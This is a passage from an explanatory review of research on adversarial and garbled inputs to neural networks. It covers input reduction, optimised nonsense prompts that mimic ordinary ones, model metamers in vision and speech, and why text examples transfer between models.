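An early result comes from Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, who only deleted words. Their method, input reduction, defines a word's importance as the confidence the model loses without it:

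importance of word i = f(y | x) − f(y | x without word i)

Here f(y | x) is the model's confidence in its original answer y. The method uses the gradient to estimate each word's importance, deletes the least important word, and repeats for as long as the answer stays the same. A more thorough version tries several deletions at each step to find the shortest input.

Feng and colleagues tested models on three tasks. In SQuAD, a model answers a question by selecting a phrase from a paragraph. In SNLI, it decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In VQA, it answers a question about a photograph. They shortened only the question, or the second sentence in SNLI, and left the paragraph, first sentence or photograph intact.

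When the SQuAD question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was cut to the single word "did", the model still selected the correct phrase, and its confidence rose from 78% to 91%. When the SNLI sentence "Two man is dancing on the street" was cut to "dancing", confidence fell from 98% to 71%. Overall, confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA.

For each task, Feng and colleagues then gave people 200 examples that the model had answered correctly. The model gave the same answers to the shortened examples, so it would have scored 100% on both versions.

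| Task | Average length after reduction (words) | People's accuracy, original (%) | People's accuracy, reduced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (with partial credit) | 2.3 | 81 | 32 |
| SNLI, follows | 1.5 for all of SNLI | 76 | 28 |
| SNLI, neither | – | 55 | 53 |
| SNLI, contradicts | – | 76 | 61 |
| VQA | 2.3 | 76 | 41 |

The evidence is strongest for SQuAD and for SNLI pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first. When the right answer is "neither", people did almost as well with the shortened sentence as with the full one, perhaps because a word on its own often neither follows from a sentence nor contradicts it.

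The problem is the SQuAD model's 91% confidence, not a lucky guess, since it had to select some phrase. High confidence is also the problem when image networks classify static. Feng and colleagues reduced the problem by training the models further to be uncertain about shortened inputs. The shortest SQuAD questions that kept their answer then averaged 5.0 words, people's score on them rose to 52%, and the model was no less accurate on full questions. Training on randomly shortened inputs didn't help. Similarly, image networks trained on random noise were still confident about some nearby inputs, and they needed to train on the worst cases.

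These small models could do only one task and could not reject a question, but current language models can reply with a clarifying question. When *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) scrambled the letters of translation instructions until they were largely illegible, the models sometimes asked for clarification but frequently translated the text anyway. This is weak evidence of a failure, because the language names and the text to be translated remained legible, and a person could have guessed the task from them.

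### Nonsense that works like an ordinary prompt

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for garbled prompts that produce the same range of answers as ordinary ones. They measured similarity by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If p* is the original prompt, p is the garbled one and d is an answer, the divergence is

KL = average of [ log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p) ] over answers d drawn using p*

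The researchers sampled 100 of the model's answers to the original prompt, then used GCG to find a second prompt that made those answers as likely as possible. The measured difference between the two prompts is zero only if both give every answer the same probability, so this is a much stricter test than checking whether a label stays the same.

When the original prompt asked for an opinion on problems that AI could cause, the garbled prompt had a divergence of 4.3, which would make each token in a 100-token answer about 4% less likely on average. For comparison, the researchers showed GPT-4 the same 100 answers and asked it for a prompt that could have produced them. Its readable guess had a divergence of 14.0, or about 13% per token. In tests on 100 prompts for the chat model Vicuna-7B, GCG searches started from GPT-4's guess and ended closer to the original than that guess in 92% of cases.

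The comparison gives the garbled prompts an advantage, because GCG made many attempts and GPT-4 made only one guess. When GCG's search was also weighted towards fluent text, its prompts still beat GPT-4's guess 81% of the time.

It is also unclear how unintelligible the prompts are. The garbled version of "Name two ways to aerate soil" still contains "aerate soil" and "ways". Replacing a single token with a placeholder generally changed the output more for garbled prompts than for ordinary ones, so the odd tokens do matter. But a person might still work out what such a prompt asks for, in which case the right answer would not be a mistake.

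The same doubt applies to *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025). Duan, Zhao and colleagues shuffled the words of a short text, added exclamation marks, and then swapped tokens to make two language models as likely as possible to translate the result back into the original. They then asked models ordinary questions about the garbled text. Some texts described invented things, so that models couldn't answer from memory, and others were simple arithmetic problems. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for the two models used to garble the texts and for five others, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B.

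| Version of the text | Invented facts, search models | Invented facts, other models | Arithmetic, search models | Arithmetic, other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93 | 98 | 74 | 88 |
| Shuffled, with exclamation marks | 48 | 54 | 16 | 27 |
| After the search | 90 | 80 | 31 | 54 |

The search evidently added something useful to the shuffled words, and most of the benefit carried over to other models. Duan and colleagues propose that models pick out the original words, ignore the rest and infer the right order as they read the question. Results were much worse when the researchers kept the original words out of the search. Models may therefore be solving a hard word puzzle rather than responding to something meaningless. Giving people the same texts and questions would show how hard the puzzle is.

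Leftover words can't explain every odd effect of a prompt. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) found readable text, unrelated to the task, that raised models' accuracy or made them keep choosing the first answer option. So a prompt can steer a model without describing the task, though it may not have the same effect as any particular ordinary prompt.

#### Why the matches are close but not exact

An image classifier must give many different images exactly the same logits. A language model need not do the same with prompts, because the number of prompts up to a given length is finite, while activations can vary continuously. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a standard language model, two different prompts almost never produce identical activations at the last token.

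The proof treats the difference between two prompts' activations as a function of the model's weights. The function is smooth enough that it must be zero either for all weights or only for a set of weights with no volume. It isn't zero for all weights, because some weights give the two prompts different activations. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same activations, and the proof shows that training by gradient descent doesn't change this. Nikolaou and colleagues also compared billions of pairs of prompts in six models and found no matches. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the proof from activations to output probabilities.

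The theorem assumes exact arithmetic and sets no minimum difference between outputs, so two prompts can still have nearly identical outputs. They can also share the most likely next token. Vicuna's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about a billion two-token prompts but only 32,000 possible next tokens, so each token is the most likely next token for an average of 32,000 of these prompts.

#### Why the search finds nonsense

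The same vocabulary gives about 10^45 ten-token prompts, nearly all of them gibberish. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, argue that searches return gibberish because they consider only how likely a prompt q makes the answer a, and not how likely anyone is to write q. They propose minimising both terms:

−log P(a | q) − log P(q)

On 371 question-and-answer pairs, GCG without the second term often found prompts that made the answer more likely than the real question did, but these prompts were far from fluent. Random sampling guided by both terms found much more fluent prompts, though they made the answer slightly less likely than GCG's prompts did.

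GCG still produced gibberish when the researchers added the missing term, so its absence can't be the whole explanation. Their own method started from a readable question, while GCG started from random tokens, so the starting point may account for part of the improvement.

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, found that optimised prompts contain more tokens that are rare in the training data than ordinary prompts do. A simple classifier that used only a few of the model's activations could reliably tell the two apart, even though their outputs were similar. The Mahalanobis detector also worked on images until the attack took it into account.

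### Matching sounds and images inside a network

Metamers are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same colour. *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (Feather, Durango and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to networks that recognise images and speech. A model metamer produces nearly the same activations as a real image or sound at a chosen layer. To make one, the researchers start with white noise and use gradients to adjust the pixels or the sound wave until the activations match, at which point the logits match too.

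People could recognise metamers generated from early layers, which keep most of the detail in a stimulus, but not those generated from deep layers, which can discard more of it.

In the larger 2023 study, Feather and colleagues tested two speech networks with 20 listeners per experiment. Both networks first convert a sound into a cochleagram, which records how strong each frequency is over time, much as the inner ear does. Listeners heard two-second clips and tried to identify the word in the middle from 793 possibilities, so guessing would succeed about 0.1% of the time. Listeners' recognition fell sharply for metamers from late layers, which sounded like noise to them, while the networks still recognised the words. The drop was similar to that for images.

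The metamers are stronger evidence than the garbled prompts because they started as noise, so they contained no leftover pieces of the original, and because people tried to recognise them. They also show that the failure isn't limited to vision.

Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise, both as images and as speech, but still not fully recognisable. Training with random changes of the same size didn't have this effect. The improvement supports the suspicion that some far images made for an adversarially trained classifier should still have their original label. However, across 25 adversarially trained image networks, the correlation between a network's resistance to ordinary attacks and how recognisable its metamers were was only 0.31 and not statistically significant.

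#### Do other networks recognise the metamers?

Other image networks generally failed to recognise late-layer metamers made for a conventionally trained ResNet-50, but did better with metamers made for adversarially trained networks. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network responds alike to inputs that other networks and people distinguish, and that adversarial training removes some of these peculiarities. Speech metamers transferred better than image metamers, perhaps because all the speech networks used the same cochleagram stage.

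If the peculiarities belong to single networks, matching several networks at once should remove them. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) did this by switching between networks every few steps, and could produce natural-looking, recognisable images even from late layers. This suggests that networks share few unrecognisable metamers. Several networks could still all label the same static "dog", because getting the same label from each network is much easier than matching each network's activations.

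Here too, distance from the original doesn't determine whether other networks recognise an image. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a gradient-free search to change a network's activations at a chosen layer as much as possible while preserving one unit's response. When the chosen layer was a late one, the resulting images were further from the originals than metamers were, yet other networks recognised them much more often.

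### Why does text transfer better?

Other networks almost never give far adversarial examples made from ImageNet photographs the same label, but text examples transfer much more often. When Feng and colleagues gave 150 shortened SNLI sentences to a model with a different architecture, it gave the same answer 81% of the time, compared with about 33% by chance. Melamed and colleagues' 2023 study tested 100 garbled prompts made for Vicuna-7B on other models and had GPT-4 rate the replies. The share with the top rating ranged from 36% for Claude 3 Haiku to 75% for Gemini Pro, compared with 71% for Vicuna-7B itself.

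The tests are not equally strict. A reply can answer the original question well without matching the original distribution of answers, and SNLI has only three labels instead of 1,000. SNLI sentences also contain accidental clues to the answer, so earlier researchers could train models to predict the label without the first sentence. Two models that learned the same clues would give a shortened sentence the same label even if the sentence meant nothing to a person.

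The search methods also help. GCG started from a readable prompt in the Vicuna experiment, and Duan and colleagues started from the original words and searched with two models together. Swapping tokens also can't create as fine a pattern as slightly changing thousands of pixels, which may leave less room to exploit one model's peculiarities.

The meaning that remains in the altered inputs is probably the most important reason. The altered handwritten digits that transferred so well were probably still readable, and many garbled prompts still contain the words that matter. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) gives similar evidence for newer language models. It shortened the worked examples in prompts while preserving the output. The shortened prompts usually worked on other models, with an average accuracy of 96.7% for those made with Gemma 2 9B, but very short ones transferred less well.
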